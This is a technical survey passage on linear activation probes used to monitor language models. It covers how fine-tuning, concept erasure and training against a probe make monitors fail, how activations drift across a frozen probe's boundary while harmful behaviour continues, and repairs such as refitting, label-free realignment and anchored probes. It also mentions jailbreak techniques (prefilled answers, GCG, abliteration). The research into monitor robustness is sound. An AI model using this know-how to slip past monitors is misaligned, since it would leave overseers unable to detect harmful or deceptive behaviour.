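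Longer training has undone a related method. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and suppress misalignment. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into many simpler features. It was fitted to the output of layer 20. During fine-tuning on bad advice, a penalty discouraged the model from pushing the selected features further in the misaligned direction than they were in the original model. After one epoch, the penalty had cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, with only a small loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. Over further epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

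Ustaomeroglu and Qu then investigated how the misalignment had come back. It still returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so those layers didn't need to change. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's at each generated token eliminated the misalignment, which showed that the relevant signal was already present there. A new search found other features at the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. These results are consistent with training having re-encoded the misalignment in new directions at or before the penalised layer.

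Coverage may affect how soon the concept returns. The projection in the persona experiment removed a whole subspace at several layers, while *BLOCK-EM* penalised only 20 features at one layer, leaving more directions the model could use. Training length also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early often avoided it. They found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, so results from one model may not carry over to another.

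The equations suggest that training should create less pressure to rebuild a concept if the developer supplies the concept's contribution to the prediction instead of erasing it. Erasure removes Z's contribution, which makes the error covary with Z. In the two-layer example, suppose the model starts with the prediction c and the developer adds Z to it during training. The error is then zero, so nothing pushes the weights toward Z, and the model still predicts c after the developer stops adding Z. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "explaining away" a concept. One of the paper's methods steers the activations toward an unwanted trait during training, so that the model need not learn the trait to fit the data. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by adding traits such as overconfidence to 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering during training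 substantially reduced how often the final model showed those traits, although the reduction varied by trait.

Another approach restricts the weight updates instead of editing the activations. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that ablating a direction is too aggressive, because the original model may use it for legitimate parts of the task. The paper's method replaces each update with the nearest one that, to a first approximation, does not change the weights' component along the unwanted direction. The model can keep using the concept as before, so the method does not create the sudden error that causes the model to rebuild the concept in the two-layer example. But if relying more on the concept would lower the fine-tuning loss, training still pushes the model to do so, and the restriction covers only the directions researchers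 have identified.

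## What it means for a monitor to survive a model update

Linear guardedness applies to every linear reader and a probe's test AUROC applies only to that probe, but both hold for a single distribution of activations X. After an update, the same inputs produce different activations X′, and neither result applies to them.

One linear probe that predicts Z from X′ is enough to show that guardedness has failed, but one probe's failure doesn't show that guardedness holds, because another predictor might still work.

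No probe can survive every possible update. In the two-layer linear network with encoder W and head w, replacing W with RW and w with (R⁻¹)ᵀw, for any invertible matrix R, leaves every prediction unchanged but turns each activation X into RX. If R reverses the direction a probe uses, an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05, and testing the model's outputs would not reveal the problem. A claim that a monitor survives therefore has to specify the reader, the inputs and the kind of update.

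### Five levels of monitoring

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* defines five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original monitor.

| Level | Reader | What stays the same | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe | Direction, linear form, layer, model | Nothing to run; labels to check that it still works |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe | Linear form, layer, model | Labelled activations from the updated model |
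| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe | Layer, model | Usually more labels, to avoid overfitting |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Model | Labels, and access to activations at several layers |
| 5 | Another model that evaluates the input or output | Nothing | A second model, but no access to activations |

If the original probe fails but a refitted linear probe works, the concept is still linearly readable but its encoding has changed. For example, Fel and colleagues trained a language model on preference data while discouraging it from relying on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe still separated the classes perfectly.

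If only a nonlinear probe can detect the concept, the layer still encodes it but no longer linearly, as in block 9 of DINOv2 under LEACE. A small advantage for the nonlinear probe is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04 to the AUROC of refitted linear ones, and the gain was similar in a model trained without a penalty on harmfulness.

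A probe at another layer can succeed because later layers have decoded the concept, as happened two layers after the eraser in DINOv2. Moving a probe to another layer without refitting it may not help, because an update can change many layers at once. Success with another model shows that the text contains evidence of the concept, but not that the updated model's activations carry it.

Refitting a probe also requires labels that developers can trust. The old labels remain valid if the concept is a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains personal information. But if the concept is a property of the model's behavior, such as deception, someone has to judge the updated model's new answers, which may be the task the probe was meant to make easier. Researchers often avoid this by running old, labeled text through the updated model. That tests whether the probe still detects the concept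 in the old text, but the updated model may misbehave in ways that text does not contain.

### Why a direction can rotate while the probe still works

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to avoid harmful answers, using a score from a frozen copy of the model as the reward. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50 degrees. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 in a model trained without the harmfulness reward. This was a single run, but a short calculation shows how a probe can keep working after such a large rotation.

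Suppose that each class has a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix S, and let δ be the difference of means. A linear probe with weight vector *w* then has an AUROC of

Φ(*w*·δ / √(2*w*ᵀS*w*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference of means affects the result only through its component along *w*, so any movement perpendicular to *w* makes no difference.

For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers that are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 1 and 25, and let δ be (2, 0). The best linear probe uses only the first number and has an AUROC of 0.92. Training then changes δ to (2, 2.4), a rotation of 50 degrees. The original probe's AUROC is still 0.92, because the classes are as far apart in the first number as before. The best refitted probe is less than 3 degrees from the original and has an AUROC of 0.93. It gives the second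 number little weight because that number varies so much within each class.

A probe can also fail without any rotation. If δ stays at (2, 0) but the standard deviation of the first number triples, the original probe's AUROC falls to 0.68. The angle of rotation alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a monitor still works. When Fel and colleagues trained models through a probe's score, the difference of means rotated by up to 62 degrees, not much more than when they used the reward, but the original probe's AUROC fell to about 0.6.

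An alarm can fail even when AUROC does not change. If an update adds the same vector to every activation, the difference of means and the ranking of scores stay the same, but many scores can cross a threshold that developers chose before the update.

### Which updates make probes stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how routine updates that were not aimed at any probe affect linear probes. Duan trained the probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes on the same held-out prompts. The study made 2,520 comparisons across four kinds of probe, twelve updates and six layers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

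Some of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose products are added to those weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share that fell by 0.05 or more | Share that fell below 0.70 |
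|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it, which probably explains most of the difference in their effects. Merging LoRA into the weights barely changed the results, so the damage comes from the weight change rather than from how the developer runs the model. Duan concludes that QLoRA is especially damaging, but the training data may account for part of the gap between QLoRA and LoRA. The QLoRA update used only safety data, while the LoRA results average over safety, privacy and general instruction data.

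The damage also varied widely between probes. These figures include all the updates, a third of which were quantization.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before update | Median change | Share that fell by 0.05 or more | Share that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
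| Unsafe prompts versus safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

The probes that were weakest before the update lost the most performance. With only four tasks, this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because when the classes are far apart, the activations can move further before many examples change places in the ranking. Training on related data may also matter, since some updates taught the model to rewrite text without personal information. But safety training did little harm to the probe that separates unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes, so training on a related behavior does not always damage a probe.

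A small drop in AUROC can accompany a much larger drop in the share of positive cases a probe catches. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Probes that read the model's response, as monitors for deception and reward hacking generally must, may also be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a check on 12 comparisons, AUROC fell by 0.082 for responses and 0.030 for prompts.

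Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes would go stale, using only information available before testing the updated model. If developers can recheck only 30% of the probes, following its ranking would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. The statistical model beat simple averages even on a family of updates it had not seen in training, but it had only a slight advantage on a model it had not seen. Its predictions can help developers decide which probes to recheck first, but they can't replace rechecking.

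### Realigning a probe without labels

In 42 comparisons, Duan refitted the probe on the updated model's activations and regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The concept was still linearly readable even though the original probe had failed.

A cheaper repair needs no labels. Developers run the same inputs through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations *x* and *x*′. They then fit a matrix A and a vector *b* so that A*x*′ + *b* is as close as possible to *x*. The original probe, with weights *w* and bias *c*, can now score the mapped activation:

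*w*·(A*x*′ + *b*) + *c* = (Aᵀ*w*)·*x*′ + (*w*·*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the new activations. Realignment therefore finds a new linear probe by using the old model in place of labels, and it can't outperform the best linear probe on the new model.

Duan tried this in 216 comparisons. In 111 of them, the probe had lost enough accuracy to need repair, and Duan counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, requiring a probe to regain only half of its lost AUROC or get above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, the updates had lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best label-free maps brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the same input in both models.

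The same method can repair much larger drift. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored their accuracy in every case tested. Such a map also worked between models trained from different random starting points, where the original probes had been at chance. These tests apparently used the paper's small transformers, which had eight layers and 256-dimensional activations, and which Dingeto had trained from scratch on template-based stories.

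Maps that could adjust only one to four dimensions recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. A pure rotation recovered about half, and nearly full recovery required stretching or shearing the activations in 16 to 64 dimensions. So much of the activation space had changed, not just the concept's direction, and rotation was only part of that change.

These tests did not cover one limit of realignment. The map estimates what the old model's activation would have been for the same input, which is what the developer wants if Z is a property of the input. But if an update made the model deceptive on prompts that the old model answered honestly, a map that reproduced the old activations perfectly would cause the original probe to classify the deceptive answers as honest.

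Ordinary fine-tuning can make a concept linearly unreadable, and then even a new linear probe cannot recover it. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra loss that kept 64 chosen words linearly readable from one layer. New probes detected the words with an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then removed the extra loss and continued ordinary language training. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 of a model never trained with the extra loss. Adding the loss back at every tenth step preserved much of the readability.

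Dingeto also notes that editing activations at that layer barely affected the model's behavior. This suggests that the model encoded the words but made little use of them, and that language training therefore did little to preserve the encoding.

### Probes that compare activations with anchors

Developers can try to build a probe that is less sensitive to changes in the activations, instead of repairing one after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by the angles between it and the activations of a few hundred fixed example inputs, called anchors. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles instead of thousands of raw numbers. The method's "global" version first joins the activations from many layers into one long vector, then measures the angles.

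If an update rotated every activation in the same way and the developers recomputed the anchors in the updated model, all the angles would stay the same. A standard probe is not protected against such a rotation.

Bakker and Louizos tested the method on two Qwen2.5 models with probes that separated unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses across these updates.

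| Model | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe lost much less accuracy than the others, but anchors alone do not explain this. Single-layer anchored probes did worse than standard ones on the 7B model under every update. The anchored activations in the table also came from the original model. Recomputing them in the updated model, as the rotation argument requires, did not reliably help and made some results worse. Reading six layers may therefore account for much of the benefit, and a standard probe that reads the same six layers would be a fairer comparison.

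Anchored probes can also transfer between entirely different models. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, standard probes performed at chance, while anchored probes often worked. An anchored probe that predicted the correct answer to multiple-choice questions reached an AUROC of 0.948 when moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. But a probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct fell to about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, where a newly trained probe reached about 0.79. Checking whether an anchored probe still works after a move therefore requires labels, even though moving it does not.

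### Why the studies disagree

The standard probes in the anchor study lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on a task where Duan found very little damage, even though both studies used Qwen2.5-7B and prompts from the same dataset. Part of the difference arises because Duan reports medians, which a few badly damaged layers hardly affect, while Bakker and Louizos average over layers. The fine-tuning data and settings may also have differed enough to matter.

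Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much more stability in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin, then used truth probes to test whether the models came to represent the figure's mistaken beliefs as true. The Llama models took on the character in 98% of identity checks, but the probe scores for those beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The paper gives two cosine similarities between the refitted and original probes. Its discussion reports about 0.97, a rotation of about 14 degrees, and its comparison of this training with a deeper kind reports an average of 0.82, or about 35 degrees.

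This result does not directly contradict the others, because it measures the angle between probes rather than the original probe's accuracy. A small rotation makes a large loss of accuracy less likely but does not rule it out. The model may also have changed less, since training on three hundred answers in a character it could already play on request may require little change to how it represents facts.

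The kind of training made a large difference on the same 70B model. A more intensive method first taught the model to prefer answers in character, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. This lowered the cosine similarity to 0.40, a rotation of about 66 degrees, while training that caused emergent misalignment lowered it to about 0.58. After the more intensive character training, both the original and refitted probes indicated that the model had come to treat some of the character's false beliefs as more true, but only the refitted probes indicated that it treated modern facts as less true when the character would have rejected them.

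Larger models may be more stable under the same training. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained two models on invented documents designed to give them hidden behaviors. They then applied probes from the original models to statements about whether people, companies and other things were real. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. In the anchor study, standard probes also lost more performance on the 3B model than on the 7B one under most of the updates. The losses were largest on Dingeto's tiny models, but those models were also trained very differently.

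Size is only one possible explanation for the difference between Qwen and Llama, which come from different developers and may differ in many other ways. The documents also made both models much more willing to describe invented companies and products as real, so a lower AUROC could mean that the probe correctly detected a change in the model's beliefs. Such a change does not easily explain why AUROC fell so much further on Qwen, since both models' answers changed substantially.

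The effect on the original probes also depended on which version of Qwen was trained. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished assistant directly, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.65. It fell only to 0.75 when they trained the same kind of update on Qwen's base model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. Further training intended to hide the new behaviors raised the AUROC on the directly trained models from 0.65 to 0.75, so more training does not always make an old probe worse.

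A change in text format can also break a probe, just as longer prompts broke the Gemini probes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probes on plain text and then applied them to statements in a chat format. On Llama, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30.

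## Training a model through a probe

When a developer adds a probe's score to the training loss and backpropagates it into the activations X, training can lower the score by changing how the model represents a text, even if the model still writes the same text.

For a linear probe with score s(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation x is w, so each training step pushes the activation along −w, the direction that lowers the score fastest. In Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the score about 1/64 as much.

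### Gradient reversal

Researchers trained networks against classifiers of the networks' activations well before they tried this with language models. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted an image classifier that could learn from labelled synthetic images and still work on unlabelled real ones. They attached a second classifier, the adversary, to the network's activations and trained it to predict which of the two sources an image came from, while training the layers below it, the encoder, to make its predictions as inaccurate as possible.

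This is a minimax game:

min over encoder and task head, max over adversary: L_task − λ L_adv.

L_task is the loss on the main task, L_adv is the adversary's loss in predicting the concept Z (here, the source of the image), and λ sets how much the adversary influences the encoder's training. The adversary is trained to minimise L_adv, while the encoder is trained to lower L_task and raise L_adv. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented this with a gradient reversal layer between the activations and the adversary. The layer leaves the activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so ordinary gradient descent on both losses pushes the encoder and the adversary in opposite directions on L_adv.

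Z may still be present in the activations even if the adversary ends up guessing. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss measures the difference between the two sources only if the adversary is the best possible one for the current activations. That is hard to ensure when the activations change at every step.

Suppose Z is 1 or −1 equally often, the activation is a single number X = *a*Z, and the adversary's score is *w*X. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−*wa*)). Gradient descent changes *w* in proportion to *a*, and the reversed gradient changes *a* in proportion to −*w*. With λ = 1 and very small steps of equal size, *w*² + *a*² stays constant, so the point (*a*, *w*) circles the origin forever. The adversary is right about every input while *a* and *w* have the same sign and always wrong while their signs differ. A new probe could predict Z perfectly except at the instants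 when *a* is zero and the activation no longer depends on Z.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure can be misleading in practice. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the tweet author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its activations.

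| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. In the sentiment experiment it was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the new classifier reached 59.7%. For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the accuracy above chance.

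Larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once helped in some cases, but none removed the information completely. Using five adversaries reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not be trained on the main task at all. Restarting the adversary periodically, or training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder, did not help further, so the kind of lag in the one-number example is probably not the whole explanation. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers should never trust the adversary's score and always check with a separately trained classifier.

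### Probes as the training signal for a language model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., September 2026) tested whether probes alone could teach a language model better behavior. Two of the models readily answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had undergone abliteration, a procedure that removes the direction a model uses to refuse requests. The paper used a third model, Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering, to study dishonesty.

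At each training step, the model writes answers to eight prompts of the unwanted kind and eight benign ones. The probes score the activation of every token in those answers, and gradient descent adjusts a set of LoRA weights to lower the loss

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + sₖ(xₜ)) + β KL(p_base ‖ p_trained).

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the activation at token *t*, and sₖ is the score from probe *k*, which is positive when the probe detects harmfulness or dishonesty. The first term is a hinge loss that pushes down every score above −1 and is zero once all scores are at or below −1. It also applies to answers to benign prompts, although most tokens in those answers should already have low scores.

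The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. The researchers compute it on answers to ordinary requests, so it discourages changes to the model's general abilities. They set β to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

They compared four kinds of detector: a single linear probe, a single nonlinear probe, a set of 16 linear probes, and a set of 16 nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probes pass the activation through a layer of ReLU units before computing a linear score. A set flags a token if any of its probes does. The harmfulness probes used layer 19, and the dishonesty probes used layers 20 to 35.

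The comparison that mattered most was between three ways of handling the probes during training:

- Frozen probes keep their initial weights throughout.
- Continuously updated probes train further after every change to the model. The researchers run the original labelled answers through the changed model and continue fitting each probe from its current weights.
- Retrained probes start from scratch after every change.

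The harmfulness probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and every refit used the same answers. The last two regimes resemble gradient reversal because the model and the probe take turns. An encoder trained by gradient reversal has to make the labelled data itself unreadable to the probe, but here the loss applies only to answers the model has just written. The model can therefore lower the loss by writing something else, even if harmful and benign texts remain easy to tell apart.

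### How activations cross a frozen boundary

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the models kept answering harmful requests. Libon and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer would be to someone seeking to do harm. On 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench test, the scores stayed above 0.40 for both models with every kind of probe.

The activations had shifted across the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose the probe's scores average 2 for harmful tokens and −2 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. An alarm that goes off above zero catches 84% of the harmful tokens. Training can lower every score by 3 by adding one constant vector to every activation. The averages become −1 and −5, the loss drops sharply, and the alarm catches only 31% of the harmful tokens. Later layers can compensate for a constant shift,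 so the model's answers need not change.

Libon and colleagues observed that in Llama, probe scores for harmful and benign text fell together within the first five training steps, and the two groups remained separable.

Refitting the probe prevents this. In the example, a refitted probe puts its boundary halfway between the new averages, at −3 on the old scale, and harmful tokens again score 2. To keep the loss low, the model's own answers must resemble the labelled benign answers more than the harmful ones, and writing harmless answers is one way to achieve that. This may explain why updated probes changed the models' behavior when frozen ones did not. The updated probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed.

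### Effects on harmful answers

Among the checkpoints in each run that kept at least 95% of the original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, the researchers chose the one that was least harmful on JailbreakBench. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 other harmful prompts, from the ClearHarm dataset. "Prefilled" means the researchers began the model's answer with a phrase agreeing to help.

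| Training | Mistral | Mistral, prefilled | Llama | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Updated set of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

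Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. It reduced Mistral's harmfulness on direct requests but was much weaker against prefilled answers, and it helped little on Llama. In a separate comparison on Mistral with matched data, probe training gave a better trade-off between safety and general ability with up to 1,000 pairs, and DPO caught up at 5,000.

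The set of 16 nonlinear probes had the best scores in the table, but refitting mattered more than the type of probe. Across all checkpoints, the four detectors had largely overlapping trade-offs between safety and ability, and varying the number of probes from 1 to 64 made little difference.

Libon and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. Scores under this attack were at most 0.13 with updated probes, but the test is hard to interpret because adding the string lowered the untrained models' scores from 0.73 to 0.52 and from 0.76 to 0.34. The string apparently disrupted models that already complied.

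Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints with updated probes, so a low score did not usually mean that the model had refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally flavorful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A request for help evading taxes led to advice on lowering them legally. Other answers looked compliant but contained only placeholders, and many, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text.

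The loss helps explain this because it specifies which activations are acceptable but gives no examples of a good answer. A recipe, a placeholder or a string of numbers can all satisfy it, and StrongREJECT counts all of these as harmless. In one recipe, a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the model had not stopped representing the word's harmful meaning.

The models trained with updated probes seldom refused, so abliteration, which removes a refusal direction, had little effect on them. It changed their harmfulness by only −0.03 to 0.07, whereas it raised that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76.

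Libon and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. The behavior learned through the probes was therefore far less durable than Llama's ordinary safety training, at least on this model. The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning may override the small LoRA update that had made the abliterated model safer, but they did not test this.

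### Effects on honesty

The honesty results were less strange. The MASK benchmark elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. On 100 prompts, Qwen3-14B's answers were consistent with its stated beliefs 47% of the time before training. After training, this rose to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear probes.

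The trained model's answers stayed coherent. When a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the trained model explained that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmark. With 100 prompts, each figure also has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the three detectors is uncertain. But the improvement over the original model is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

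### Whether the concept stays monitorable

Libon and colleagues conclude that the models could still be monitored after training. They fitted new linear probes to the selected checkpoints and tested them on held-out answers from the same datasets. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Model | Before training | After training with an updated linear probe | After training with 16 updated nonlinear probes |
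|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes also detected harmfulness after the model was trained with frozen probes, reaching an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, even though the frozen probes had failed as a training signal.

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiments, this time to test whether the original probe still worked. They used the same models and KL weights, with one random seed, and tested on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the probe used in training was refitted along the way. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86.

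The two papers therefore agree that a refitted probe can still read the concept. This is the second of the five levels of monitoring, and Libon and colleagues call a concept monitorable if it passes. Only Fel and colleagues report results for the first level, which uses the original probe, and that probe failed. Refitting the training probe keeps it useful but doesn't keep the model's activations compatible with the original probe.

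A constant shift can't explain the fall in AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of scores unchanged. The hinge loss may have lowered harmful scores more than benign ones, because it only pushes down scores above −1. In the example with averages of 2 and −2, 93% of harmful tokens start above that threshold, compared with 31% of benign tokens. If the harmful average drops from 2 to −1 while the benign average stays at −2, the AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.64, even if the two groups remain well separated in some other direction.

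After longer training, the old probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.30 after 400 updates on Mistral, while refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Reversing the old probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.70, but a developer would need new labels to discover that the scores had reversed.

Keeping old probes at other layers would not help either. The loss used activations at layer 19, but its gradient also passed through the earlier layers, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

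Two comparisons support the idea that the gradient through the probe did the damage:

- In one, Fel and colleagues used DPO with preferences from a model that rates harmfulness. On Mistral this reduced the JailbreakBench score from 0.70 to 0.25, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.86. A large change in behavior therefore does not have to break a probe.
- In the other, they started with a loss that scored the trained model's output using a frozen copy of the original model, and then added the hinge loss from a fixed probe on the trained model's own activations. Without the hinge loss, the original probe's AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.84 on Llama. With it, the figures were 0.67 and 0.74.

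The second comparison is stronger because only one part of the training changed, but it still includes just one run on each model.

Fel and colleagues also found a larger drop in helpfulness than Libon and colleagues had. At the same loss strength, training with a refitted probe lowered the JailbreakBench score to between 0.05 and 0.07 by update 50, but the models answered only 36–52% of harmless requests. Libon and colleagues had reported refusal rates of at most 6% on harmless requests. They measured this at selected checkpoints instead of a fixed late step, and their training included benign prompts at every step, while Fel and colleagues used only harmful ones. The two studies may also have counted incoherent replies differently, since these are neither answers nor refusals.

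Among checkpoints that answered at least 80% of the harmless requests and kept 95% of the original performance on general tests, Fel and colleagues found lowest JailbreakBench scores of 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. The original probe's AUROC at those checkpoints was 0.64 and 0.52, respectively. They compared this method with one of their own, which they tuned over more settings, so the exact size of this method's disadvantage is uncertain.

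Training through the probe also made the activations longer. In these runs, the hinge loss ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice as long as the original model's median, so a low loss could partly mean that activations had passed that limit. In the longest runs, the answers turned into repeated fragments of text.

### What refitting requires

Labels for refitting are easy to get for harmful text but harder to get for dishonesty. Libon and colleagues' new dishonesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on lies the model had been told to tell, the kind of data they were fitted to. On MASK, where models lie under pressure, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training did little harm to the probes, but they were already mediocre on the behavior that training had improved.

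The main tests in both studies also used fixed sets of labelled answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a probe would catch a harmful answer that the trained model wrote itself. Successful training leaves few such answers to test on, and those that remain may be the ones whose activations the probe scores as most benign.

### Weaker pressure on a smaller model

Adding a probe to the loss does not always do this much damage. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic online comments. They wanted the model to learn from the text without becoming more toxic, so they added a frozen linear probe's toxicity probability to the language-modelling loss.

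The probe penalty had small effects. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%, a difference of three replies on the 100 test prompts. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty. Newly trained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. Cycling through ten probes instead of using one did not reduce toxicity further.

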